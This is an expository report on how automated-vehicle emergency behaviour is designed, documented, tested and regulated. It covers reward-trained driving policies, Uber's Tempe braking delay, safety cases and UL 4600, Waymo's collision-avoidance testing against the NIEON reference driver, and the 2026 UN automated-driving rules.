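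Dagda and colleagues conclude that each rule mainly teaches its own behaviour. This may not hold for priority, because removing either of the other two rules also brought back most of the priority violations. All three rules reward slowing down, so removing any of them may make the model less inclined to brake. A developer who edits one rule in a reward therefore has to retest the others.

The percentages in the table probably understate the problem, because they seem to be shares of all samples, including those where a rule didn't apply. The model's separate score for following distance implies violations in about 10% of the cases where that rule applied, compared with 5.9% in the table. If the same is true of priority, the table's 6.1% could mean that the car failed to give way in a large share of the cases where it should have.

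The model never drove in these tests, so they don't show how its errors would build up. The same checker both trained and graded the model. The priority check required the car only to begin slowing, not to stop in time. The final model braked more and accelerated less than the other two reward-trained versions, but the study didn't measure unnecessary braking.

### A hand-written teacher

Dagda and colleagues' first step combines the methods in another way. A developer writes a driving program, lets it drive in a simulator and trains a network to copy its recorded driving. This produces plenty of consistent demonstrations, including emergencies too dangerous to stage with people. But the network also copies the program's omissions, as it did on icy roads. And if the program can detect a pedestrian who is hidden from the network, the recordings show braking for no visible reason. Waymo's *Demonstrably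 safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes training smaller models that can run in the car to copy large learned models. This avoids a programmer's omissions but gives up the readable rules.

A hand-written expert can also choose the lessons. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, a study from June 2026, trained a policy by trial and error on simulated emergencies. Software that invents emergencies often produces crashes nobody could avoid, which teach the policy little except to be timid. The researchers used an "expert" to identify these cases. Its emergency judgement is short:

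- If the car is about to hit something in front or to the side, brake to a stop.
- If another vehicle is approaching fast from behind and the road ahead is clear, accelerate.

The expert is given the exact future path of every other vehicle, and it never swerves. An emergency counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. Mei and colleagues trained the scenario generator to favour solvable emergencies, which cut the unsolvable ones from 606 to 20, or from about 4% to 0.1%. The policy was trained by driving through the emergencies rather than by copying the expert, with extra time on those that another model predicted it would fail.

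| Training | Crash rate, normal traffic | Crash rate, staged emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Unfiltered emergencies | 16.0% | 35.8% |
| Mostly solvable emergencies | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| The same, with extra practice on likely failures | 11.8% | 31.4% |

The expert's own contribution is the difference between the second and third rows. It is small compared with the variation between training runs, typically one to three percentage points, so it could be partly chance. The full method did clearly better than recorded traffic alone, but it still crashed in 12% of normal scenarios, so it is far from ready for the road.

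The short rule also limits what the policy can learn. It may label an emergency solvable by using advance information about the other driver's actions that a real car would have received too late. It also labels an emergency unsolvable if only a swerve would have prevented the crash, so the generator learns to avoid such emergencies. The policy would then get little practice at swerving, the manoeuvre most likely to prevent a crash at high speed because it takes much less road than stopping. Mei and colleagues propose replacing the rule with a group of more advanced experts, which could allow the policy to get that practice if at least one of them can swerve.

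## Recording the design choices so that others can examine them

A rule or a trained network determines how a car behaves in an emergency, but neither contains the reasons for that behaviour. Anyone who read Uber's code before the Tempe crash would have found a one-second pause. They couldn't have learned from the code why Uber chose one second over half a second, or what was supposed to protect a pedestrian during the pause. A design record is a written account of such a choice, with its reasons, its evidence and the name of whoever approved it.

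Even a developer who only wants the car to obey the law has to make choices like this. Bin-Nun, Derler and colleagues (2022), in *How should autonomous vehicles drive?*, had two teams independently turn the same two Nevada traffic rules into formal rules for a computer. They concluded that traffic rules leave too much to a driver's judgement to be translated directly, so whoever translates them has to fill in the gaps. Some are easy to fill. Singapore's guidance, for instance, exempts automated vehicles from the duty to check the rear-view mirror before changing lane. Others, such as how close is too close, affect when the car brakes.

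### What a record has to contain

A useful record of an emergency-driving choice has eight entries:

1. The situation in which the choice applies, including the speeds and the software version.
2. The options the engineers considered. If there was only one, a reviewer should know that.
3. The value they chose, and any other values it depends on.
4. The human standard behind it, such as an attentive driver or a person who is expected to take over.
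5. The evidence, including tests that went badly.
6. The known cost, such as more unneeded braking.
7. Who approved the choice, and whether that person also proposed it.
8. What would reopen it, such as a higher test speed or a rise in false alarms.

The last entry is easy to leave out, but it matters because a number often stays in the code long after the conditions that justified it have changed. For example, a jerk limit that is harmless at 40 km/h may still be in place when the cars start driving at 70 km/h.

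### A record for Uber's one-second delay

The crash investigation recovered enough of Uber's reasoning to fill in about half of such a record. The other entries in this table are examples of what a developer could have written.

| Entry | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Software version 2018.071.3p1, at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). Preventing a collision would take braking above 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³ | Investigation |
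| Options considered | No delay; half a second; one second; one second with an immediate alert; gentle braking during the delay | Illustrative |
| Value chosen | Hold back braking for one second, with no alert at the start. Depends on the braking and jerk limits above | Investigation |
| Human standard | An operator who is watching the road, with hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and who takes over in a real emergency | Investigation |
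| Evidence | Reason: false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres | Investigation |
| | Data: false alarms per 1,000 km with and without the delay; operators' response times in staged emergencies | Illustrative |
| Known cost | The car travels about 19 m at 70 km/h before it may brake. It doesn't brake hard if a crash is unavoidable | Investigation; distance calculated |
| Approved by | The responsible engineer and a safety manager from outside the development team | Illustrative |
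| Reopen if | An operator misses a hazard; the number of people in the car changes; test speeds rise | Illustrative |

Uber's self-driving division would have found the approval entry hard to complete. According to the NTSB, it had no safety manager whose only job was to assess the risk of road testing, so the head of operations did this alongside other duties.

The human standard entry should have led an assessor to ask when the operator would find out that the car wasn't going to brake. The operator would find out only after the delay. Even an alert at the start of the delay would have come too late in Tempe, because the impact followed 1.2 s later and Marc Green's standard response time for an unexpected event is 1.25 s. The delay was therefore safe only if operators braked before the car had recognised an emergency. But Uber expected them to step in only when a collision was truly imminent,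 so a conscientious operator might have waited to see whether the car would respond.

The assessor could then have asked for evidence that operators were watching the road, and Uber's own files contained evidence that some were not. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phone use. It fired nine and gave the other nine further training. Uber told investigators that it checked the in-car video infrequently, usually after someone reported a problem, so it may well have missed others.

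In autumn 2017, Uber went from two people in each test car to one, which let it run more cars. The second person was there to log events but might also have noticed a driver watching television. If the delay was already in place by then, the last entry in its record would have required someone to reconsider the delay when the second person was removed. If the delay was added later, whoever wrote its record would have had to count on only one person in the car from the start.

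It is easy to ask the right question after a crash. Uber could have written "operators are trained to watch the road" under evidence, and a busy manager could have signed it. But a later reviewer could have checked that specific statement against the phone violations. Listing the values that the delay depended on would also have led the reviewer to the more damaging jerk limit.

### From single choices to a safety case

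A safety case connects many such choices to the conclusion that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. Other industries developed the method first, often after a disaster. A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The argument is rarely a proof, because good evidence makes a claim about a car in traffic more likely but not certain. The people who write or review the case therefore look for defeaters, which are reasons the claim might be false or the evidence might not support it.

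Here is an invented fragment about braking for a pedestrian:

- **Claim:** on a dry road at up to 40 km/h, the car stops for a pedestrian who steps out 10 m ahead.
- **Argument:** the car responds in 0.2 s, during which it travels 2.2 m. Braking at 8 m/s² takes another 7.7 m, for a total of 9.9 m.
- **Evidence:** measurements of response time and braking, and 300 track trials with a dummy in which the car always stopped in time.

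A reviewer might raise these defeaters:

| Possible defeater | What it does to the case | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes take half a second to reach full force | The car needs 12.6 m, so the claim is false | Limit the speed to 34 km/h |
| Rain cuts the available braking to 5.9 m/s² | The car needs 15.4 m, so the claim can't extend to wet roads | Limit the speed to 30 km/h in rain |
| In the trials, the dummy stepped out 15 m ahead | The trials aren't evidence about 10 m | Repeat them at 10 m |
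| The dummy was adult-sized and the trials took place in daylight | The car may respond more slowly to a child at night | Test this, or keep the car off such streets at night |

The first defeater is a calculation that refutes the claim, even though the car passed every trial. Passing all 300 trials also does not rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%. At that rate, a fleet that met ten such pedestrians a day would hit someone about every ten days. The argument therefore also needs an estimate of how often people step out in front of the cars.

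### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is the main standard for safety cases of this kind. UL, an American safety-standards organisation formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, published it in April 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes the 281-page document as the car industry's first dedicated safety standard for fully autonomous vehicles. The third edition added lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

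The standard requires a safety case, built from claims, arguments and evidence, that covers the vehicle and everything else that contributes to its safety. According to UL, assessors concentrate on whether the case is reasonably complete and well formed. Developers must also produce a few specific documents, including a hazard log, which is a running list of the dangers they have identified. The standard gives long lists of topics for developers to consider, but according to its scope clauses, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, these lists aren't exhaustive and meeting the requirements may not be sufficient.

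UL 4600 covers the validation of machine learning, but UL points out that it doesn't set a pass mark or an acceptable level of risk. "We're not standardizing the product," said Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who worked with UL on the standard. Two developers could both comply, one with a one-second braking delay and the other with none, if each had a complete argument. The standard does make it harder to avoid explaining such choices. It probably wouldn't have applied to Uber's test car even if it had existed in 2018, because it doesn't cover road testing. UL says anyone can read the standard free online after registering, so outsiders can at least find out what a developer's safety case should contain.

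### What developers have published

Waymo has described how it builds its safety case but hasn't published the case itself. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) call *Building a Credible Case for Safety* a methods paper rather than a results paper. It groups hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's hardware and software architecture, its driving behaviour, or the running of the service.

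A second Waymo paper is more specific. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out twelve criteria that the company uses to decide whether a new version is ready for the road. Several affect emergency driving:

- **Collision avoidance:** the company compares the system with a reference driver, such as NIEON, and sets a minimum score that varies between groups of scenarios.
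- **Predicted collision risk:** it estimates collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with a human benchmark.
- **Impeded progress:** it sets target rates for improper stops and slowing. This puts some limit on a car that avoids collisions by braking for everything.
- **Vulnerable road users:** it reviews notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists and others from all the other criteria together.

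Waymo (2025) says that no autonomous vehicle company had previously shared this much detail about its safety processes. The paper helps outsiders ask better questions, but they can't check the answers because it leaves out the targets. In collision avoidance, for example, good results in some scenarios can presumably offset bad ones in others, and the extent depends on a passing score that readers don't have. The paper also excludes the design work done before approval, so it wouldn't explain why a car waits a certain time before braking.

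Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should agree on what to measure before they set minimum scores. This is a fair reason not to present Waymo's scores as a standard for everyone, but Waymo could still publish them as its own. Waymo has explained in other papers how it sets some of its targets.

Among other developers, Aurora has published the structure and topics of its safety case, and Gatik has announced a framework for having its safety case assessed. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) contrasts Waymo's openness with what it says are Tesla's attempts to keep even basic data from the public.

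### What a learned policy adds

In a learned policy, much of the driving judgement comes from the training data and the reward, so the record has to cover these as well as the finished network.

The record should show who drove in the demonstrations, how the developer chose those drivers and which clips it removed. Waymo's ChauffeurNet paper describes the clips but not what qualified the drivers as experts.

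The record should list every reward and penalty used in training, with its weight and the reason for that weight. It should also list the actions available to the policy and any limits on them, such as the 4 m/s² cap on braking in the self-play study from Tartu.

Developers should record which data, code and simulator produced each version of the driving software, and which cars run it. They should change one thing at a time where they can, so that they can tell which change helped. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash tested several changes at once, so it could not show which one helped.

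After each retraining, the developer needs to test the new version in the same fixed set of emergencies as the old one and keep the measurements. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and both versions of a policy brake at 8 m/s². The old version responds in 0.3 s and stops 3.8 m short of the pedestrian. The new one takes 0.5 s and stops 1.0 m short. Both pass a test that only counts collisions, but the new version has lost nearly three-quarters of the margin.

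Fixed scenarios lose their value if developers tune the policy to them, so an assessor should hold some back and replace any that the developers have seen.

### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a standard form for recording much of this. A Reward Report has six sections: basic details of the system, what it is meant to optimise, whom it affects, how it works, how the developers tested it, and how they will maintain it. The designers update the report while the system is in use, and a changelog records what they changed and why.

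Many of its questions suit a driving policy well. It asks how the designers scaled the parts of the reward, and whether they reweighted, filtered or discarded any data. It also asks about known cases of "reward hacking", in which a system earns its reward in a way nobody intended. The Tartu policy's detour around the stop line would belong in that answer. Another question is how the system would behave under a different specification. Dagda and colleagues produced that kind of evidence by retraining their model with one traffic rule left out each time.

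The form has room for safety standards and test results, but it doesn't require a hazard log or a set of emergency scenarios, so a developer would need to add those. The form also relies on honest answers, since it doesn't require an outsider to check them.

Gilbert and colleagues completed example reports for a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. The last is the closest to driving, but none of the four comes from a company that makes automated vehicles. There is no well-known case of such a company adopting this type of report since.

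### Explanations generated from a planner

Design records explain why people built a system in a certain way. Some researchers also want the system itself to produce a reason for each action. With such systems, including Nvidia's Alpamayo models, it is difficult to make sure that the stated reason is the real one.

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tried to solve this by building the explanation into the decision. They worked with an experimental planner from the developer Motional, which had learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. It considers 146 possible paths, scores each one for how human-like it is, and picks the best. The researchers changed it as follows:

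1. They removed the last layer of the network, which produced the scores.
2. In its place they put a layer that estimates how well each of several concepts applies, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle".
3. They added a new scoring layer that receives only those estimates.
4. They trained the two new layers to recognise the concepts and to choose the same paths as the original planner, and left the rest of the network alone.

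In simulation, the new planner drove about as well as the old one. The researchers then tried it in a real car on a closed course and a private lot, with a safety driver who could see the concepts on a screen.

| What the car did | What the driver first assumed | What the screen showed | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped near a passenger pick-up zone | It was stopping for the zone | Close to another vehicle | It moved off once the driver had taken it farther from some parked cars |
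| Stopped beside a traffic cone | It was stopping for the cone | Approaching a stopped vehicle, though there was none | It stopped in the same place after they removed the cone |
| Stopped for a cyclist | The planner had reacted to the cyclist | Less than 1% for "close to cyclist" | The planner had ignored the cyclist, and separate hand-written rules had stopped the car |

The cyclist test is the most valuable of the three. The car looked safe from outside, but the low reading made the driver more cautious, and a later analysis showed that the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist.

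The explanations are less reliable than these cases suggest. On held-out data, the concept layer was right only 54% of the time on average, and when it reported that a concept applied, it was correct in about 23% of cases. Yet the new planner chose the same path as the original about 95% of the time, so the numbers behind the concept labels probably carry other information that the labels don't describe. In the pick-up zone test, the researchers also used a variant in which the concepts ran alongside the original planner and had no effect on its decisions.

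### An explanation for a passenger and one for an auditor

Kenny and colleagues then ran an online experiment in which 120 people watched videos of the three events. One group saw the concept-based explanations, while the other was told each time only that the car had learned from expert human drivers. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the safety driver's mistaken first assumption, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.4 with the concept-based explanations and 5.5 without them.

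That is a large difference, but the experiment measured only whether people gave up one wrong belief, not whether they could predict what the car would do next. The comparison was also a weak test, because the other group's explanation contained nothing about the event.

The researchers left a fourth event out of their main results. In that event, the car braked for no visible reason, and the explanation was again that it was approaching a stopped vehicle. Further analysis traced the braking to a fault in the part of the planner that proposes paths. Participants who saw this wrong explanation were also significantly less likely to agree with the driver's first assumption, so people can evidently find an explanation convincing even when it is wrong.

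Passengers and auditors need different explanations. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, focuses on short, clear explanations for passengers, but notes that accident investigators need comprehensive ones that are guaranteed to be correct. These would include what the vehicle observed and which road rules and signs it acted on. In the cone test, "stopping for a vehicle ahead" might have reassured a passenger, but an auditor would also need the sensor data, which would show that no vehicle was there.

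An auditor would want many tests of whether an explanation matches how the system works. Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, distinguish such tests from asking users whether an explanation helps them, and report that researchers on autonomous driving have mostly done the latter. For example, if the explanation is that the car stopped because of a cone, an auditor could remove the cone and see whether the car still stops.

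### Trade secrets and empty paperwork

Developers have reason to keep records private, because driving data and trained networks are expensive to produce and a competitor could copy them. Kenny and colleagues withheld the trained model, the videos and the code for training the car's planner, citing intellectual property and data privacy. Others can apply the method to public data, but they can't check what happened inside that car.

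Developers have better reason to keep some entries secret than others. A rival could gain a lot from a developer's training data, but very little from learning that the developer's cars brake at up to 8 m/s², which anyone can estimate by filming one. People who share the road with these cars have a strong reason to know the braking limits, any deliberate delay and the human standard behind them. The public learned Uber's values only because the NTSB published them after a woman died. A developer could publish these entries and show the rest to an assessor in confidence. The public would then have to trust the assessor, so it would help to publish the assessor's unanswered questions along with the verdict.

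The other objection is that extensive documentation can make weak evidence look strong. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has warned that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe and can leave out whatever suggests otherwise. In their 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues reply that publishing Waymo's approach should help counter this concern. Publishing the approach helps a little, since outsiders can object to the method, but they can't tell whether Waymo left out an unfavourable result if it doesn't publish the results.

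Developers can also write down the pass mark before they run a test, keep the failures on file and pay someone outside the project to look for defeaters. This takes time, and full records for every number in the software would bury the important ones, so it makes sense to start with the values that can change whether, when or how hard the car brakes or swerves. An assessor can then pick some of those values from the code or the training settings and ask for the records behind them, instead of reading only the records the developer chooses to hand over. This would also expose any choice that nobody had written down.

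## Testing and approving a controller before release

After recording its design choices, a developer must test whether the finished controller handles emergencies safely. In many countries, an authority must also approve the car before it goes on sale. Emergencies are too rare on the road to wait for, so developers stage them, mostly in simulation.

### Building a library of emergencies

Waymo calls its programme Collision Avoidance Testing. As Kusano and colleagues describe it, the programme covers conflicts that somebody else starts, such as a driver running a red light, and assumes that the car's sensors are working properly. Waymo runs it before starting driverless service in a new area, and wants the results within several weeks of choosing a software version. The engineers build the scenarios like this:

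1. They describe conflicts in a fixed vocabulary: the types of road user, where each one starts and ends up, what it does, and any signs or signals. They drop combinations that can't lead to a conflict or can't occur in the operational design domain.
2. They add features that could make a conflict harder, such as a blocked view, a steep hill or a low sun.
3. They compare the list with police crash records, the SHRP2 recordings, dashcam footage and Waymo's own test drives, and fill the gaps. These sources also supply realistic speeds and accelerations.
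4. They stage versions of each conflict on a closed track, with real vehicles or mannequins, and record the car's sensor data. They can then change another road user's position or speed in the recording to make the conflict more urgent. If a conflict is too dangerous or impractical to stage, they simulate it from scratch.
5. They run the reference driver, NIEON, with several different response times. If its collision rate barely changes, the scenarios can't tell a good driver from a slightly worse one, and the engineers collect more.

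In the last step, for example, if NIEON collides in 10% of 400 scenarios, a slower version would have to collide in about 13% for the difference to be statistically significant.

Waymo's engineers added scenarios to the library when the company expanded from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix. Its test cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians there, and in San Francisco they encountered groups of more than 20 people about 50 times as often. In the new scenarios, someone breaks out of a crowd into the road, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or a person jumps down from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

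Waymo then compared the library with 419 simulated collisions from a different source. In each, a test driver had taken over on the road, and a simulation of what the car would otherwise have done ended in a crash. A quarter (106) matched nothing in the library, and 46 of those involved a vehicle leaving a parking space or driveway in an unusual way. Waymo added the missing scenarios. Kusano and colleagues take the result as evidence that the library already covered most conflicts, but one in four is a lot to miss for a library meant to represent what the car will meet. The paper doesn't report a second check on fresh events, which would show whether the additions had closed the gap.

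### Checking the simulator on a test track

All scored runs take place in simulation, using the same driving software as the real car. A simulator can give that software more time to compute than it would have on the road, so the engineers slow each part of it to its 95th-percentile run time in the real car.

To check the simulator, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software version. It requires the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, and the simulated car to be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment in most runs. A simulated car that is ahead has usually slowed down less, so the simulator's errors should make the driving system look worse than it is.

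The real car keeps driving itself even if it hits something, so these checks use only soft targets such as pedestrian and cyclist mannequins. The 52% of scenarios that involve other vehicles get no equivalent check. Comparing totals could also miss errors that cancel out, for instance if the simulator produced a false collision in one scenario and failed to reproduce a real one in another.

The same software can also score differently from one run to the next. When Waymo repeated the evaluation about ten times, the number of collisions in a group of scenarios nearly always varied by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios, which is five or six collisions in an average group of about 370. A version that beat NIEON by three collisions in one run could therefore fail in the next.

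### The pass rule

Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 safety groups, according to the type of conflict and the other road user involved. It also scores two broad groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. In each group *g* it counts collisions, *C*, and serious-injury events, *I*, and requires

$$C_{\text{ADS}}(g) \le C_{\text{NIEON}}(g) \quad\text{and}\quad I_{\text{ADS}}(g) \le I_{\text{NIEON}}(g)$$

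There are 74 comparisons. A crash counts as a serious-injury event if an injury model estimates that the probability of serious injury is at or above a threshold.

| Person at risk | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Occupant, in a crash between vehicles | 5% |
| Child pedestrian | 1.5% |
| Any other pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 10% |

The child threshold is lower because the injury model doesn't allow for age, and the lower part of a vehicle is more likely to strike a child. Waymo also makes NIEON respond faster in the pedestrian and cyclist groups by reducing the constant *a* in its response-time formula. Reducing it by 0.2 s, for example, would make NIEON respond 2.8 m earlier at 50 km/h. Waymo says it tightens these settings over time, but the paper doesn't give their values.

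A group's total can still hide a weakness. Suppose NIEON collides in 40 of a group's 400 scenarios. A car that collides in 38 passes, even if in 20 of those it hits someone stepping out from behind a van whom NIEON would have avoided. The car's quicker reactions prevented enough collisions in other scenarios to make up for these.

Waymo also doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they happen. Half the scenarios in a group might involve cars pulling out of driveways, which happens every day, and half might involve cars reversing the wrong way down a street, which is rare. A version with five more collisions than NIEON in the driveway scenarios and ten fewer in the reversing scenarios would pass the test but crash more than NIEON on the road.

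### What Waymo reported

Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues report that the system met the criteria for both collisions and serious injuries. They don't say how many collisions the system or NIEON had, so a reader can't tell by how much the system passed.

Waymo reported that its new software had more collisions than the previous version in a group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and did no further testing, since the software still passed that group of scenarios. That may well have been right, but Waymo let a judgement about driving override a worse score, so the judgement belongs in a design record.

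The comparison with NIEON had worsened by only one collision, partly because the car's new behaviour also changed the point at which NIEON began to react. The standard can therefore change with the software it is used to test.

The test leaves out conflicts that the automated car starts. It is also a poor check for unnecessary braking, because every scenario contains a real conflict. The collision count excludes impacts to the rear of the car, and neither count includes crashes in which a driver outside the original conflict hits the car after it stops or swerves.

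Two of Waymo's 2025 release criteria help fill these gaps. One is the estimate of collisions per million miles, which accounts for how often situations arise, and the other is the target for improper stops.

### Testing a manoeuvre outside its training conditions

Chandra Shekar and colleagues varied the physical conditions of one manoeuvre, the J-turn, with no other traffic, whereas a library of traffic conflicts varies what other people do. Their controller had learned when to switch between reversing, steering, counter-steering, accelerating and braking. It had a reported success rate of 90.11%, but its developers had tested it only on dry asphalt and from a single starting condition.

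The researchers simulated every combination of these settings, 1,152 in all:

- four types of weather, with friction coefficients from 0.9 down to 0.6
- four waiting times between placing the car on the road and starting the manoeuvre
- four reversing speeds at which the car begins to steer, and three headings at which it begins to counter-steer
- day or night, and three lengths of recording after the manoeuvre, none of which should matter

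To pass, the car had to turn 180°, give or take 10°, while the controller was active. It also had to be nearly settled at the end, rotating at no more than 20° a second and sliding at an angle of no more than 15° for the last half-second. The second requirement was new, because training had scored only the car's final heading, collisions and jerk.

| Simulated trials | Share that passed |
|---|---|
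| All | 16.9% |
| Start after 0.5 s | 0% |
| Start after 2.5 to 6.5 s | 17.0% to 27.1% |
| Clear or cloudy | 20.1% |
| Rain | 22.6% |
| Fog | 4.9% |
| Best of the 12 pairs of switching points | 56.2% |
| Worst six pairs | 0% |

Day or night made no difference, as expected. Rain did not worsen the results either, although friction was lowest in rain. The fog result is unreliable because the car was already rolling when those trials began.

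The fall from 90% to 17% makes the controller look more fragile than it probably is. Many of the trials used switching points that no developer would choose. In others, the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator had placed the car, when it was probably still settling on its suspension. With the best switching points, 54 of 96 trials passed. Leaving out the 24 that started after half a second gives 54 of 72, or 75%. That is still well short of 90%. The sensitivity to the starting state is also a concern, because a car may be pitching or bouncing when an emergency begins.

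The choice of score also mattered. The simulator's own, looser score accepted any final heading within 25° of a half-circle, measured over the whole run. It ranked one pair of switching points as the best, with 54.2% success, but with that pair the car never completed the turn under control, typically stopping at 158° and coasting the rest of the way. A braking test that counts only collisions has the same weakness, since it would pass a car that avoided the pedestrian but ended up sideways across the next lane.

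The researchers also drove two J-turns with a real car, at a low speed that the simulations had suggested was safe. The car turned 179.3° and 170.7°, so both runs met the heading requirement. The simulator had predicted the shape of the manoeuvre well, but it had also reported sideways acceleration of about 4.9 *g*, which no tyre can produce on asphalt. Braking and swerving at the limit depend on tyre forces, so a developer would have to fix this error before using the simulator to test either.

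### Asking people to judge the driving

A car can avoid every collision and still alarm the people around it, so some researchers ask people what they think of its driving. *Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol* (Tang, Zillmann and colleagues, 2026) adapts Alan Turing's test of whether a person can tell a machine from a human. Thirty licensed drivers shared a simulated motorway with a pink car. A person in another room controlled the car in half the drives, and a computer model called i4Driving controlled it in the other half. The participants believed that a computer always controlled it. They described its behaviour aloud, then rated how realistic it was from 1 to 7.

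The researchers counted ratings of 5 to 7 as "human" and 1 to 3 as "model", and ignored the 4s. On that basis 67.3% of the judgements were correct, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The participants also rated the model significantly less realistic and less predictable than the person, so they evidently noticed a difference, although the researchers conclude that people couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

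The labels in the paper's results table seem to be swapped, since the table lists 108 judgements of the human driver from only 90 drives. If they are, people mistook the model for a human in 40 of 77 cases and correctly recognised the human driver in 68 of 79.

The participants' spoken comments were more useful than the score because a developer can act on them. Half the participants mentioned that the model had failed to merge and had driven onto the shoulder or vanished. The researchers traced these failures to a technical fault and to the model ignoring vehicles behind it. Sixteen participants said it cut in on them sharply.

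The Turing test has limits as a safety test. Tang and colleagues used it to test a model of ordinary drivers that other researchers could use as simulated traffic, and none of their three situations was an emergency. Driving like a human is also a different goal from driving safely. A controller that always responded in 0.2 s might fail because it was better than a person.

Another approach is to score a planned path against the reasons that different people might have for wanting it. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, applied this to a car behind a slow cyclist on a road where overtaking is illegal. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and doesn't want a car behind for long. The score for a path is

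$$S = B(w)\sum_i w_i F_i$$

*F<sub>i</sub>* is how well the path suits person *i*, averaged over the path's duration, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that person's weight. *B* lowers the score if the weights are unequal, and makes it zero if anyone's weight is zero. Once someone has set the weights, *B* is the same for every path, so it can't change which path scores highest.

With equal weights, overtaking the cyclist with the smallest gap scored best of four simulated paths, and staying behind scored worst. The formulas help explain this odd result. At any moment, a car that is 1 m closer than the cyclist's comfort distance still scores 0.82 out of 1 for spacing. A car that has followed for ten seconds too long scores only 0.14 with the driver, and loses as much with the cyclist if it is also too close. Averaging over time is a poor way to judge an emergency because it makes a brief danger count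 for even less. A path that scores 1 for nine seconds and 0 for one second still averages 0.9.

The "human reasons" are formulas the researchers wrote, based partly on studies of behaviour, so the result doesn't show that real cyclists would prefer the close pass. The method does make the weights visible, and the winning path changed when the researchers varied them. An assessor could ask a developer for the same kind of analysis.

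In the controllability study of BMW employees, experts agreed with one another no better than ordinary drivers did. A developer that relies on an expert panel instead of formulas or members of the public should therefore first check that the panel's members can recognise known good and bad responses.

### What the new UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in two documents with a shared technical basis, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written by lawyers before the vote, explains how they differ. The UN Regulation is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before sale. It binds the countries that apply it, which recognise one another's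 approvals. The GTR is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether and how to write it into law.

Both apply to systems from Level 3 upwards. According to Inside Global Tech and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a manufacturer has to:

- show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver
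- run a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the system's life, and have it audited
- submit a safety case for an authority or assessor to review
- show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible
- monitor the vehicles in service and report significant safety events
- fit equipment that records safety-relevant data

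Waymo's comparison of 70 simulated scenarios with track runs is one example of how a manufacturer might show that its simulator is credible.

The UN rules contain few fixed tests. In the UN session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group says the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. This is very different from the motorway regulation, which sets fixed thresholds. A manufacturer can't pass by tuning its car to a few known tests, but the assessor has to judge the manufacturer's own numbers.

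According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a British paper from September 2026 found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. An assessor who wants to challenge a braking choice under a requirement with no assessment provision would have no set procedure to follow.

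Because crashes are rare, monitoring after release depends on a useful warning sign. The European Commission tested several on the SHRP2 data, comparing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes with normal driving. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would correctly identify the crash about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. These measures are good enough to compare two software versions over millions of kilometres, but less useful for identifying individual dangerous moments, because normal driving is so much more common that most alarms would be false.

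### When the rules take effect

Regulation 185 will take effect on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives them six months to do so. In June, UN News reported that the regulation would enter into force in roughly one month, but a month after the vote was roughly when the objection period began.

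GTR 26, by contrast, has existed since June but doesn't bind any manufacturer until a country adopts it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, explains that a successful vote establishes a GTR immediately. Each country in the agreement is then expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it, or to explain in writing why it can't.

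### Explaining the human standard

In a proposal to UNECE dated 31 May 2026, the UK suggested guidance that manufacturers should explain how they apply the competent and careful standard. A July revision added that manufacturers could combine approaches and that no approach was presumed better than another.

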